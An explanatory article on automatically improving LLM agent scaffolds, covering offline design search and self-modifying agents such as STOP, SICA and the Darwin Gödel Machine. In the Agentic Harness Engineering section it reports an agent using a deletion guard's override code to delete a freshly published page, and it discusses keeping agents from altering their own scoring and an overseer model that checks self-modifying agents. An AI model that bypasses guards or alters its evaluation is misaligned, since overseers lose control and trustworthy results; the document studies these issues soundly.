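# Offline search over agent designs and agents that modify their own running code

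## What a scaffold is and the two ways of changing it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands or operating other software. Every agent has two parts. The base model is the trained language model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold is the code around the model, which supplies its instructions and tools and determines what happens after each reply. In recent years researchers have built systems that automatically improve the scaffold without changing the weights. In some of these systems, a separate program tries out designs and delivers a finished agent, while in others the agent edits its own code.

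*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Improving the scaffold means changing $\Sigma_t$ to $\Sigma_{t+1}$ while keeping $\theta$ fixed. Many 2026 papers call the scaffold a "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which explains that Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

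### What the code does

A language model can only produce text, so the scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file. It does this in a loop. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task and a description of each tool, and sends it to the model. The reply may contain a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a command. The scaffold picks out the request, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the run hits a limit on steps or cost.

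*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, and finds the same seven parts in nearly all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety permissions, the coordination of helper agents, and the places where users can add extensions. The smallest agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines long, with one loop, one prompt template, one tool (a command shell) and a list of past messages. Its reported scores on bug-fixing tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the scores come from different models and dates.

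So content matters much more than length. Barbaste and colleagues point to an experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose program automatically improved a similarly bare agent until it solved 71.9% of a standard set of bug reports. When Lin's group tested the components separately, they found that the improvement came from the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that sits between the model and its actions), and that the rewritten system prompt alone did not produce it.

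### A bug-fixing agent with a crude edit tool

An agent that fixes bugs can illustrate the whole subject. It receives a folder of code and a bug report, and its only tool for editing files overwrites the whole file. To correct line 212 of a 900-line file, the model has to write out all 900 lines, 899 of them unchanged. This takes time and money, since providers charge by the amount of text a model produces, and each copied line is another chance for error. A tool that edits single lines would need only the line number and the new line.

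Real systems have started from this point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave their first agent a shell and an editor whose description rules out partial edits. The first agent that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built for *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* could also only overwrite files. Both agents later wrote themselves tools for making smaller edits. By 2026 such tools were standard. For example, the baseline agent in *SWE-Edit* (2026) edits a file by replacing one exact string with another.

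The crude tool is a limited handicap. On a file-editing test that Robeyns and colleagues constructed, the original agent already scored 0.82 out of 1, and the next fifteen versions scored between 0.82 and 0.96. An agent with a shell can also change a single line with a command. A better edit tool makes a common operation easier and more reliable for the model, and most scaffold improvements are similarly modest.

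The bug fixer here is the task agent, which does the work a user wants done. The program that proposes and writes changes to it is the improver, which many papers call the meta-agent. To give the improver feedback on whether a change helped, developers use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with automatic scoring. The usual benchmark for bug fixers is SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets the report and the code and submits a correction, which the benchmark checks by running tests the agent has not seen.

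The agent must not be able to change how it is scored. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition, which lets a candidate scaffold revise its own internal checks but not the final assessment. Developers also need held-out tasks, which are not used to propose or select changes. An improver that has studied fifty failed bug fixes may produce a scaffold that suits those fifty bugs and few others, so held-out tasks give a better estimate of how the agent will do on new work.

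### Replacing the tool from outside and from inside

Suppose first that the developers use an outside program to improve the task agent. This improver reads the agent's code and the records of its failed runs, and finds that the agent keeps damaging long files while copying them. It writes a new version of the agent with a line editor and runs that version on the benchmark. Then it tries other designs, perhaps one that replaces exact strings and one that checks the file after each edit. When the budget runs out, the developers deploy the best design, and the agent's code does not change after that.

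This is offline search, as in Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), where a fixed improver writes one task agent after another. The improver can use information that the finished agent will never have. *Raven* (2026) describes a system called Growing Harness, in which the optimizer reads evaluator feedback and error records that are unavailable to the deployed agent, and development and service run as separate loops. But the improver does not benefit from its own discoveries. An improver that starts out overwriting whole files will still do so after designing a hundred agents with line editors.

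On the inside route, the developers give the agent its own source code and ask for an improvement. They can do this because the scaffold is itself a folder of code, and the agent's job is to edit code. The agent has to write the new line editor with the old edit tool, by overwriting the whole tool file. It can then use the line editor for every job, including later work on itself. One reason Robeyns and colleagues give for building such a system is that better coding may help with later improvements, "hopefully compounding". Computer scientists call a system self-referential when its improver is part of the code it is allowed to change.

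The agent can edit its own code between versions. It edits a copy, which is tested on the benchmark before it replaces the original or joins it as another starting point. The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way. The outer loop is the procedure that runs the tests and chooses which version to build on next, and the agent cannot edit it in that system.

An agent can also change its scaffold while it works. Suppose an agent is halfway through fixing a user's bug and has written out the same 900-line file three times. It writes a line editor, loads it, and uses it for the fourth edit, without running a benchmark in between. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) names two such systems: Gödel Agent, which modifies its own logic at run time, and Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a shell and writes new tools while it solves a task.

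Many things change during a run without changing the scaffold. For example, the conversation grows with every step, and the code may shorten it when it gets too long. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* does not count this as a revision if the rules for storing and shortening the conversation stay the same, but a new rule about what to remember can count as one.

### Who writes the change, and when it takes effect

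These cases differ in who writes the change and when it takes effect, and any system can be described in the same terms. Either a fixed outside program or the system itself writes the change. The change takes effect either after the new version is tested or immediately, during the current run.

The usual labels combine who writes a change with when it takes effect. "Offline search" suggests both an outside author and a delay, while "self-modifying" suggests a program that alters itself as it runs. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) sorts several systems, including ADAS and Gödel Agent, by what they edit and who does the editing, not by timing. But authorship and timing can vary independently. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes its own changes but doesn't use them until they have been tested. An outside program could watch the bug fixer at work and swap in a line editor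 in the middle of a task, with no test at all.

Who writes a change determines whether a better tool can help make the next one, because only a system that edits with its own tools can use its improvements to them. The timing of a change determines whether a test or a person has a chance to catch a mistake before it affects real work. For example, a faulty line editor that deletes the wrong line lowers a benchmark score in a tested copy, but damages a user's code in a running agent.

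### The Gödel machine

The best-known theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself is older than language-model agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, on one condition: it must first prove that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, perhaps not very well. The other searches systematically for pairs, each made up of a piece of rewriting code and a proof about that code. The standard for "useful" is a utility function $u$, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

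$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$ and $T$ the end of the machine's life. The expectation $E_\mu$ averages over the ways the environment might respond. The machine runs the rewriting code only after proving that $u$ is higher if it switches now than if it continues searching. Continuing would include finding any better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and assuming that they are consistent. The machine may even replace its utility function or its proof searcher, but only when the result scores higher under the current utility function, so it cannot adopt a new goal just because that goal is easier to satisfy.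 In terms of the two questions, the Gödel machine writes its own changes and they take effect in the current run. It requires a proof before making a change, where other systems use a test.

The proof must start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and the environment. This requirement makes the scheme fail for an agent built on a language model. Before adopting the line editor, the bug fixer would have to prove that the tool will improve its future work, counting the effects of all the later changes the tool leads to. The model's computation is arithmetic on known numbers, so one could write it down as axioms. But nobody knows how to derive from billions of weights what the model will do with an unfamiliar tool, and nobody has axioms for the bug reports that users will send next year. Common sense is a poor substitute for proof. Zhang and colleagues note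 that an extra tool may look like an obvious benefit and still confuse the agent, depending on the model's training and the setting.

Schmidhuber's axioms include probability theory, so uncertainty alone is not an obstacle. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for complex learning systems. That seems right, so a stronger theorem prover would not be enough by itself, because someone would still have to supply a true and usable description of the agent's surroundings.

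Even if proofs were available for some changes, a gate that accepted only proved improvements would still miss infinitely many real ones, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They also prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else, if it has to handle all possible programs. For any such gate, one can construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. This is a worst-case result, and gates could still work well on the changes an actual agent proposes.

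Guarantees become possible again when the question is narrow enough. If developers fix the tasks, the time limit and the number of candidates, a gate can run every candidate and compare the scores. This guarantees only a better score on those tasks within that time limit, which may not be what the developers wanted. Today's systems rely on this narrower guarantee. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a coding benchmark. Wu and colleagues require somewhat more than a higher score. Fresh test results must support each change strongly enough to keep the chance of accepting even one useless change during the whole run below a chosen limit. This guarantee still covers only the score that the developers declared in advance.

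## Search by an outside optimizer that delivers a fixed agent

In offline search, an improver that never changes keeps producing new versions of a task agent. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express this in two equations:

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t), \qquad r_t = U(\mathcal{E}, \pi_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy, the task agent's whole way of working after $t$ changes, and $\mathcal{E}$ is its environment, such as a maths problem with a known answer. The utility function $U$ gives the policy a score $r_t$. The improver $I$ takes the policy and its score and produces the next policy. $I$ has no subscript because the same program makes every change.

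Real systems go beyond these equations. Their improvers usually see many earlier versions and not only the latest. If $A_t$ is the archive of all versions so far with their scores, the step becomes

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(A_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup \{(\pi_{t+1}, r_{t+1})\}$$

After $N$ rounds, the developers must also take one version from $A_N$, usually the one with the highest score, and release it without the improver. The improver's proposals may still get better during the search as it gets more examples to draw on.

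### Meta Agent Search

An early example is Meta Agent Search, from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). Its improver ran on GPT-4 and designed agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but later systems use much the same loop.

Hu and colleagues gave the improver a framework of under 100 lines that handles calls to the model. The improver had to write only one function, which takes a question and returns an answer. The function could call the model many times with different prompts and run ordinary code on the replies. The archive started with five to seven hand-written designs. In one, the model reasons step by step. In another, it criticises and revises its own answer, and in a third, several copies of the model debate.

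In each round, the improver received the whole archive, including code and scores, and an instruction to propose an "interestingly new" agent. It replied with its reasoning, a name and the code. It then reviewed the proposal twice, checking for mistakes and for too much similarity to earlier designs. The system ran the new agent on validation questions, a small set used to guide the search. If the code crashed, the improver received the error message and could try up to five times to fix it. The system then added the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score was low. The search stopped after 25 or 30 rounds, and Hu and colleagues measured the results on separate test questions.

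| Benchmark | Validation / test questions | Best hand-written design | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 128 / 800 | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| Maths in several languages (MGSM) | 128 / 800 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 128 / 800 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32 / 166 | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in reading, where a partly correct answer earns partial credit. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The gains in reading and maths are large, while those in general knowledge and science are small enough for the intervals to overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the harder questions. If so, a better arrangement of calls to the same model would not help much.

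They also ran the search on ARC, puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The best agent there writes five candidate programs, collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and three simulated experts, revises each program three times and combines the best three. Its method of generating several answers and refining them came from round 3 of the search, and its kinds of feedback came from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

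Hu and colleagues read this history as a sign that the archive helps the improver. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this idea in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by hiding most of the archive. On the test questions of the same four benchmarks, agents averaged 55.9 points when the improver was given only the seven starting designs, 55.2 when it was given the seven best designs so far, and 52.2 when it was given the whole archive. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs varied a lot, but the results don't support giving the improver every past design.

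### Agentic Harness Engineering

By 2026 researchers were applying this kind of search to full coding agents. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with an agent whose only tool was a command shell. They improved it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as rebuilding a database from a damaged log file. Barbaste and colleagues cite this experiment on the value of tools and memory. A separate program, the Evolve Agent, writes the edits to the coding agent and cannot change its own code. The process is therefore offline search by the definition above, although Lin's group describes it as self-evolution.

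The coding agent's scaffold is a folder with separate files for seven kinds of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills (instructions the agent loads when relevant), helper agents and long-term memory. The Evolve Agent can write only in this folder, so it cannot raise the score by disabling a check in the scoring program or changing the model settings to use a stronger model.

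Each round starts with two attempts at every task. A program called the Agent Debugger reads the records of these attempts and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed. The Evolve Agent reads the report and edits the scaffold. For every edit, it must record the failure that prompted the edit, the likely cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the system compares these predictions with the tasks whose results changed, and undoes edits that did not work.

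One task was to render a scene and save the image. In both attempts the agent saved a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while cleaning up. The Evolve Agent added a rule to the prompt and a guard to the shell tool that recorded which files had passed a final check and blocked commands that would delete them. The prediction listed this task and three others. The rendering task went from no successes in two attempts to two. But the guard also accepted an override code, and on a web-server task the agent used the code to delete a page it had just put online. The Evolve Agent later closed this loophole, and the web-server task then also succeeded in both attempts.

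The Evolve Agent's predictions that a task would be fixed were right 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Over nine rounds, it also made 43 predictions that a task would break, but only five were right, and it missed 40 other breakages. The predictions are therefore a fair check on whether an edit does what its author intended, but developers have to rerun the tasks to find most side effects.

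Ten rounds of search, which took about 32 hours, raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, or six to seven more tasks out of 89. OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold scored 71.9% overall but did slightly better than the optimized agent on the 30 hardest tasks. The search and the final score used the same 89 tasks, so the 77.0% is not a held-out result.

Lin and colleagues then froze the scaffold and tried it elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the bug-fixing benchmark, it solved 75.6%, against 75.2% for the starting agent. That is two more problems, although the evolved agent also used 12% less text. (The 71.9% that Barbaste and colleagues give for bug reports appears in Lin and colleagues' results as Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.)

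Changing the base model gave a clearer result. On the original 89 tasks, the frozen scaffold raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus's from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4, the model used in the search, gained 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used in the search but only 2.3 at the medium and highest settings, less than any of the other three models. Lin and colleagues think the search had fitted the step and time limits to that one setting. The scaffold transfers to other models on the tasks that shaped it, but the evidence that it solves more new tasks is weak.

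### What stays fixed in a fixed agent

A fixed agent is one whose scaffold code no longer changes. Its answers still vary, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied scaffolds from a similar search system called Meta-Harness. One fixed scaffold, run 128 times on a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, answered correctly 122 times. The search had still helped, since the original scaffold never found the article it needed in 128 attempts.

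An agent's stored memory can also change while its code stays the same. Lin and colleagues' agent has a long-term memory file and a short-term one that the coding agent manages while it works. By the end of the search, the Evolve Agent had written twelve lessons in the long-term file. Developers can release these lessons as a read-only file. If they let the agent keep adding notes after release, its behaviour may change in ways the benchmark didn't measure, because every test attempt began in a fresh, isolated environment.

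Developers often do not control the base model. It usually runs on a provider's servers, and the scaffold holds only the address and the model's name, so the provider can replace the model behind that name. Hu and colleagues used dated versions, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125", which prevent silent replacement for as long as the provider keeps them running.

A new model can also change which scaffold is best. On the ARC puzzles, the best design with GPT-3.5 scored 13.7%, well ahead of every hand-written design. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same design scored 38.7%, slightly below a hand-written one (39.3%) and far below another design from the same search (48.3%). Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because it was poor at judging its own answers, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision.

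### The case for releasing a fixed agent

The argument for a fixed agent is that its test results and inspection findings still apply when users run it. This assumes that developers release the same agent they tested, that people can read it before release, and that it does not change afterwards.

Developers can easily release a different version of an agent from the one they tested. In Lin and colleagues' published pseudocode, each round scores the current version and then edits it. If the score is a record, the procedure saves the edited version, which has not yet been run. This may be an error in the write-up, since the text describes the reported agent as the best configuration from the run. The printed algorithm in *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. Its improver makes two variants of a scaffold, one with new tools and code and the other with new instructions,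 and then merges them. The algorithm accepts the merged scaffold if the better of the two variants beat the old version. The next round runs the merged scaffold, but one accepted in the last round is never run. Developers can close both gaps by running the benchmark once more on the exact files they plan to ship, with the same model and settings that users will get.

The premise about reading is also sound, provided that someone reads the code. Hu and colleagues name readability as a safety advantage of searching in code, and they ran the generated agents in isolated containers and inspected them by hand. Reading the code of their best ARC agent reveals a fault in a step that is described as structuring the reviewers' comments and removing repetition. The code actually splits the comments into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model that revises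 the program gets a jumble of words. The agent still had the highest score, so the fault could not be seen from the score.

Scaffolds get harder to read as they grow. In Lin and colleagues' final agent, the shell tool alone has 1,364 lines, and El and colleagues warn that automatically designed systems are difficult to audit before deployment. Inspection is good for finding dangerous commands, leaked test answers and broken steps like the jumbled comments, but much worse for predicting how a model will respond to the text and how well the agent will perform. For example, the system prompt in Lin and colleagues' final agent contains 79 lines of sensible-looking advice on working carefully. When they added only this prompt to the starting agent, the success rate fell slightly, from 69.7% to 67.4%.

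Offline search produces a file that nobody has to change, but the agent stays the same after release only if the developers leave that file alone, make the agent's memory read-only, and keep the same model version. Its faults then persist along with its strengths. For example, an agent that deletes its own finished work will keep doing so until someone releases a new version.

When these conditions are met, I is no longer involved and the argument holds, but it establishes only that users get the agent the developers examined. That agent may still not suit next year's work.

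### How a fixed design ages

The main objection to a fixed agent is that tasks and models change while the agent does not. Two papers report how finished scaffolds perform on tasks they were not designed for. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, agents designed for maths scored about 70 to 72 points on reading comprehension, above the 65.8 of the hand-written designs but well below the 79.4 reached by a search on reading comprehension itself. On science questions they did no better than the hand-written designs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a scaffold that an optimizer improved on three tasks about making computer systems run better. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, with no clear gain on unrelated ones.

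The mix of tasks can matter even within one benchmark. When Lin and colleagues gave the starting agent only the evolved memory, it solved 63.3% of the hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, while the complete evolved agent solved 53.3%. The search had selected for the overall average, and 55 of the 89 tasks were of medium difficulty. A user with mostly hard tasks might have been better off with a different version. *Turbo Harness* (2026) similarly notes that Meta-Harness applies one scaffold to every future task, although an easy coding task may need only a quick edit and test and a difficult one may need special tools.

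A fixed agent can also become outdated when new models appear. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the best scaffold depends on the model, so developers must retune it whenever the model changes. The transfer results above suggest that this is too strong, since an old scaffold can still help a new model. But a better model may still make the old agent obsolete. Kim and colleagues compared a small model in an optimized scaffold with a model four times its size in the original scaffold, on questions that require facts from more than one article. Across all questions, the small model did better on a single attempt. On the hard questions, it never outperformed the larger model, however many attempts both had. With 128 attempts, it solved 71% to 73% of the hard questions at least once, compared with 71% before optimization and 78% for the larger model. The search mostly made the small model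 more reliable on hard questions that it could already solve occasionally.

Developers can slow this ageing by searching for more general improvements. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reject any edit that mentions a particular task or is triggered by words found only in certain tasks. With this rule and their other changes, a GPT-5.4 agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds. They report that the scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. *SoL-Pi* (2026) searches across a wide range of programming environments and offers preliminary evidence that such improvements can carry over to new environments.

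The other remedy is to search again and release a new fixed agent. Hu and colleagues propose using feedback from users to keep improving agents after deployment. Each new release then needs its own tests and inspection, and the search costs money. El and colleagues calculated how many questions an agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, falls below that of a hand-written design. On two of their four benchmarks, it took about 15,000 questions. On the other two, the new agents never became cheaper per correct answer, because they also cost more to run. Prices and models have changed since 2025, but the cost of a search is still easier to recover when an agent does a great deal of similar work between searches.

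## Agents that rewrite their own code between tested versions

Developers who search again for a new fixed agent start the second search with the same improver as the first. If that improver tends to miss a certain kind of failure, it will probably miss it again. The developers could build another program to improve the improver, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that the top program would still be fixed, however many levels the developers added. A fixed improver's design limits how it can change the task agent. A second program can widen those limits, but it has limits too, so it would need a third program to improve it, and so on without end.

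### One program that edits itself

The alternative is a self-referential program, whose improver can edit the improver. Yin and colleagues describe one step of such a system like this:

$$\left(\pi_{t+1},\; I_{t+1}\right) = I_t\bigl(\pi_t,\; I_t,\; r_t,\; g\bigr)$$

The policy $\pi_t$ and its score $r_t$ mean the same as in offline search. The new symbol $g$ is the goal, such as solving maths problems as accurately as possible. The improver $I$ now has a subscript because it can change after every step. It is also one of its own inputs, so $I_t$ can read its own code and write the improver that replaces it.

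For example, when the bug-fixing agent writes itself a line editor, the tool becomes part of both $\pi_1$ and $I_1$, because the agent uses the same tools on users' code and its own code.

The regress argument is easy to overstate. Yin and colleagues argue that human-designed parts stop a fixed improver from searching every possible design, which is true when the improver may edit only certain parts of an agent. But an improver that can write any Python program could in principle propose any design, because Python can express any computation. In practice, a search makes a few dozen proposals, and the improver's prompt, tools and information affect which designs are likely to be among them. A fixed improver is therefore unlikely to propose some good designs, and experiments are needed to find out whether a self-edited improver finds them more often.

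Self-reference does not remove every limit either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. The four systems below also keep the base model's weights fixed, so the same model generates the ideas for every change. Robeyns and colleagues found that an agent's first ideas strongly influenced its later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to continue with worse suggestions.

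### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early system of this kind dates from 2023. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used GPT-4 to rewrite a program that does nothing except improve other programs. This improver takes a scoring function $u$, a starting solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The first version, which they call the seed improver, is short. It puts the starting solution and a description of the scoring into a prompt, asks the model for several improved solutions, scores them and returns the best one. The solutions are pieces of code, and the improver is a piece of code as well, so the improver can work on itself. It only needs a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

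$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

Here $D$ is a set of downstream tasks, each with its own scoring function and starting solution. To compute an improver's meta-utility, the system runs it on every task and averages the scores of the solutions it returns. An improver that raises one solution from 0.5 to 0.7 and another from 0.2 to 0.4 has a meta-utility of 0.55 and an average gain of 0.20. All improvers begin with the same solutions, so ranking them by meta-utility or by average gain gives the same order.

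The recursion is then a single line:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

In the first round, the seed improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the scoring function. GPT-4 writes several new improvers, the seed improver tries each one on the downstream tasks, and the best becomes $I_1$. In the next round, $I_1$ does the same to its own code.

In the main experiment, the downstream task was a puzzle, learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, though a few labels are wrong. The program must predict the labels of new strings within a short time limit, and $u$ is its average accuracy on 20 such puzzles. While rewriting itself, the improver had access to its own code and a description of the meta-utility, but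 not to the puzzle. GPT-4 therefore could not simply write a good parity solver into the improver, and had to find better ways of searching for solutions. After ten rounds, one improver kept a list of the three best solutions so far and divided its requests between cautious refinements and more random attempts.

The procedure takes a lot of compute because one search runs inside another. Scoring one candidate improver means running it on all the downstream tasks, and each run calls the model many times. Zelikman and colleagues therefore limit the number of calls.

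The model, the downstream tasks, the meta-utility and the rule that each new improver replaces the last all stay fixed. The replacement rule is a weakness because the improver being rewritten is also the code that compares the candidates. If a rewritten improver compares them badly, no outside check rejects it, and the system has no earlier version to return to. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, some runs selected improvers that accidentally returned the original solution, and progress stopped. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that one bad round can lead to further deterioration, and that some approaches may benefit from keeping several improvers instead of one.

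"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)" also points out that an improver that does well on downstream tasks may not be good at improving itself. The paper uses a meta-utility that measures only downstream performance, in the hope that the two abilities are correlated. Later systems depend on similar assumptions.

### Testing a copy from outside

The next three systems move the test out of the code that the agent can edit. Let $a = (\pi, I)$ be a whole agent, with its way of working and its improver, and let $A_t$ again be the archive of versions and scores. One round then has four steps:

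$$p = \text{select}(A_t), \quad a' = I_p(a_p, A_t, g), \quad r' = U(\mathcal{E}, a'), \quad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup \{(a', r')\}$$

The outer loop selects a version $p$ from the archive. The improver in $p$ uses records of earlier tests to write a modified copy of the agent, $a'$. The outer loop then runs $a'$ on a benchmark to get its score $r'$, and adds both to the archive. Only the step that writes the copy uses code that the agent can change.

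An agent that replaced its own edit tool halfway through a job could break the tool it needed to finish. If it edits a copy of its code, its own tool keeps working and it can correct mistakes in the new one. Robeyns and colleagues enforce this with an overseer, a language model that regularly checks on the running agent. They instruct the overseer to intervene immediately if a self-improving agent tries out new features in its own running code. The agent should instead start the new version separately from a working directory, or write scripts to test the new part.

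Writing and testing a bad copy still takes time and money, but the version that wrote it remains in the archive unchanged. In all three systems, the outer loop also keeps some copies that score lower than the versions they came from. The systems differ in how scores affect which version they build on next.

### SICA

SICA (self-improving coding agent), by Robeyns and colleagues, has the simplest selection rule, which is that the best version so far makes the next change. Each round begins by testing the newest version on a set of benchmarks. The outer loop then picks the highest-scoring version in the archive and prompts it to study the earlier results, choose one improvement and add it to its own code. The result becomes the newest version, whether or not the change helped.

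A published log describes one such round. The agent first called a helper agent that compared earlier versions, examined the benchmark problems with the best and worst results, and consulted a reasoning model. The helper recommended a new tool to summarise differences between versions of a file. A second helper wrote the tool and fixed it until its own tests passed, which took about five and a half minutes and cost a little over 4 dollars. A third helper tried to check the tool by running the whole agent, but the command failed after two minutes. It then tested the tool alone with a short script, which passed, and the agent submitted its work. The benchmark run in the next round was therefore the first full test of the new version.

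The score that decides which version is best includes cost and speed. For a benchmark result $s$ between 0 and 1, a cost of $c$ dollars and a time of $t$ seconds per problem, the utility is

$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

An agent that scores 0.50 at 2 dollars and 120 seconds per problem has a utility of $0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60$. A second agent that scores 0.55 at 6 dollars and 240 seconds per problem has a utility of $0.275 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.425$. The second agent solves more problems, but at its cost and speed it would need a score of 0.90 to match the first agent's utility. If an agent is still working on a problem after 300 seconds, the benchmark program stops it and halves its utility for that problem.

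Robeyns and colleagues wanted a practical agent and not simply the highest score, but half of the utility comes from low cost and speed, regardless of whether the answer is right. An agent that immediately gave up on every problem, at no cost, would get a utility of 0.50, which is more than the second agent.

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds at a cost of about $7,000, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmarks were 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style programming problems, and two sets they made themselves, one on editing files and one on finding where code defines a name. The SWE-bench score rose from 17% for the original agent to 53% for version 14, and the last version scored 51%.

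The table shows some of the versions. The utilities in its last column are only estimates, because they come from applying the utility formula to the published averages, with equal weight for the four benchmarks and no penalty for timeouts.

| Version | Latest change | SWE-bench score | Cost per problem (dollars) | Time per problem (seconds) | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original agent | 17% | 1.91 | 130 | 0.59 |
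| 3 | Better choice of editing method | 22% | 1.84 | 127 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for an editing component | 38% | 2.70 | 148 | 0.57 |
| 9 | Tool for finding definitions in code | 47% | 2.03 | 126 | 0.64 |
| 12 | Faster version of that tool | 44% | 1.58 | 104 | 0.67 |
| 13 | Shorter summaries of edits | 27% | 1.66 | 113 | 0.63 |
| 14 | More selective reading of code files | 53% | 2.20 | 117 | 0.66 |
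| 15 | Not listed | 51% | 1.70 | 115 | 0.68 |

Version 4 had the best SWE-bench score up to that point, but it was slower and more expensive than version 3 and did worse on the competition problems, so by this estimate version 3 made the next change. The drop at version 13 did little harm because version 12 was still in the archive with a higher utility. Over the whole run, the SWE-bench score tripled, but the estimated utility rose only from 0.59 to 0.68. The other benchmarks improved much less, and the cost and time per problem fell only slightly.

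Part of the rise in the SWE-bench score from 17% to 53% was probably chance, because the score jumped 16 points at version 4, where the listed change only simplified some tests. The five-minute limit also held the original agent back. Robeyns and colleagues say that the first score may be lower than one would expect from the model, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. The agent did get better at the job as they defined it, but part of the gain came from learning to work within a tight time limit.

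### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA builds only on its best version, so it ignores a change that lowers the score now but would make a much better agent possible later. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives such changes a chance. It starts with one agent and picks each parent, the version that will write the next one, by a weighted lottery. Zhang, Hu and colleagues calculate the weight of agent $i$ from its benchmark score $\alpha_i$ and the number $n_i$ of its children that can still edit code:

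$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

The first factor rises steeply with the score, and the second falls with each working child. An agent's chance of being selected is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive.

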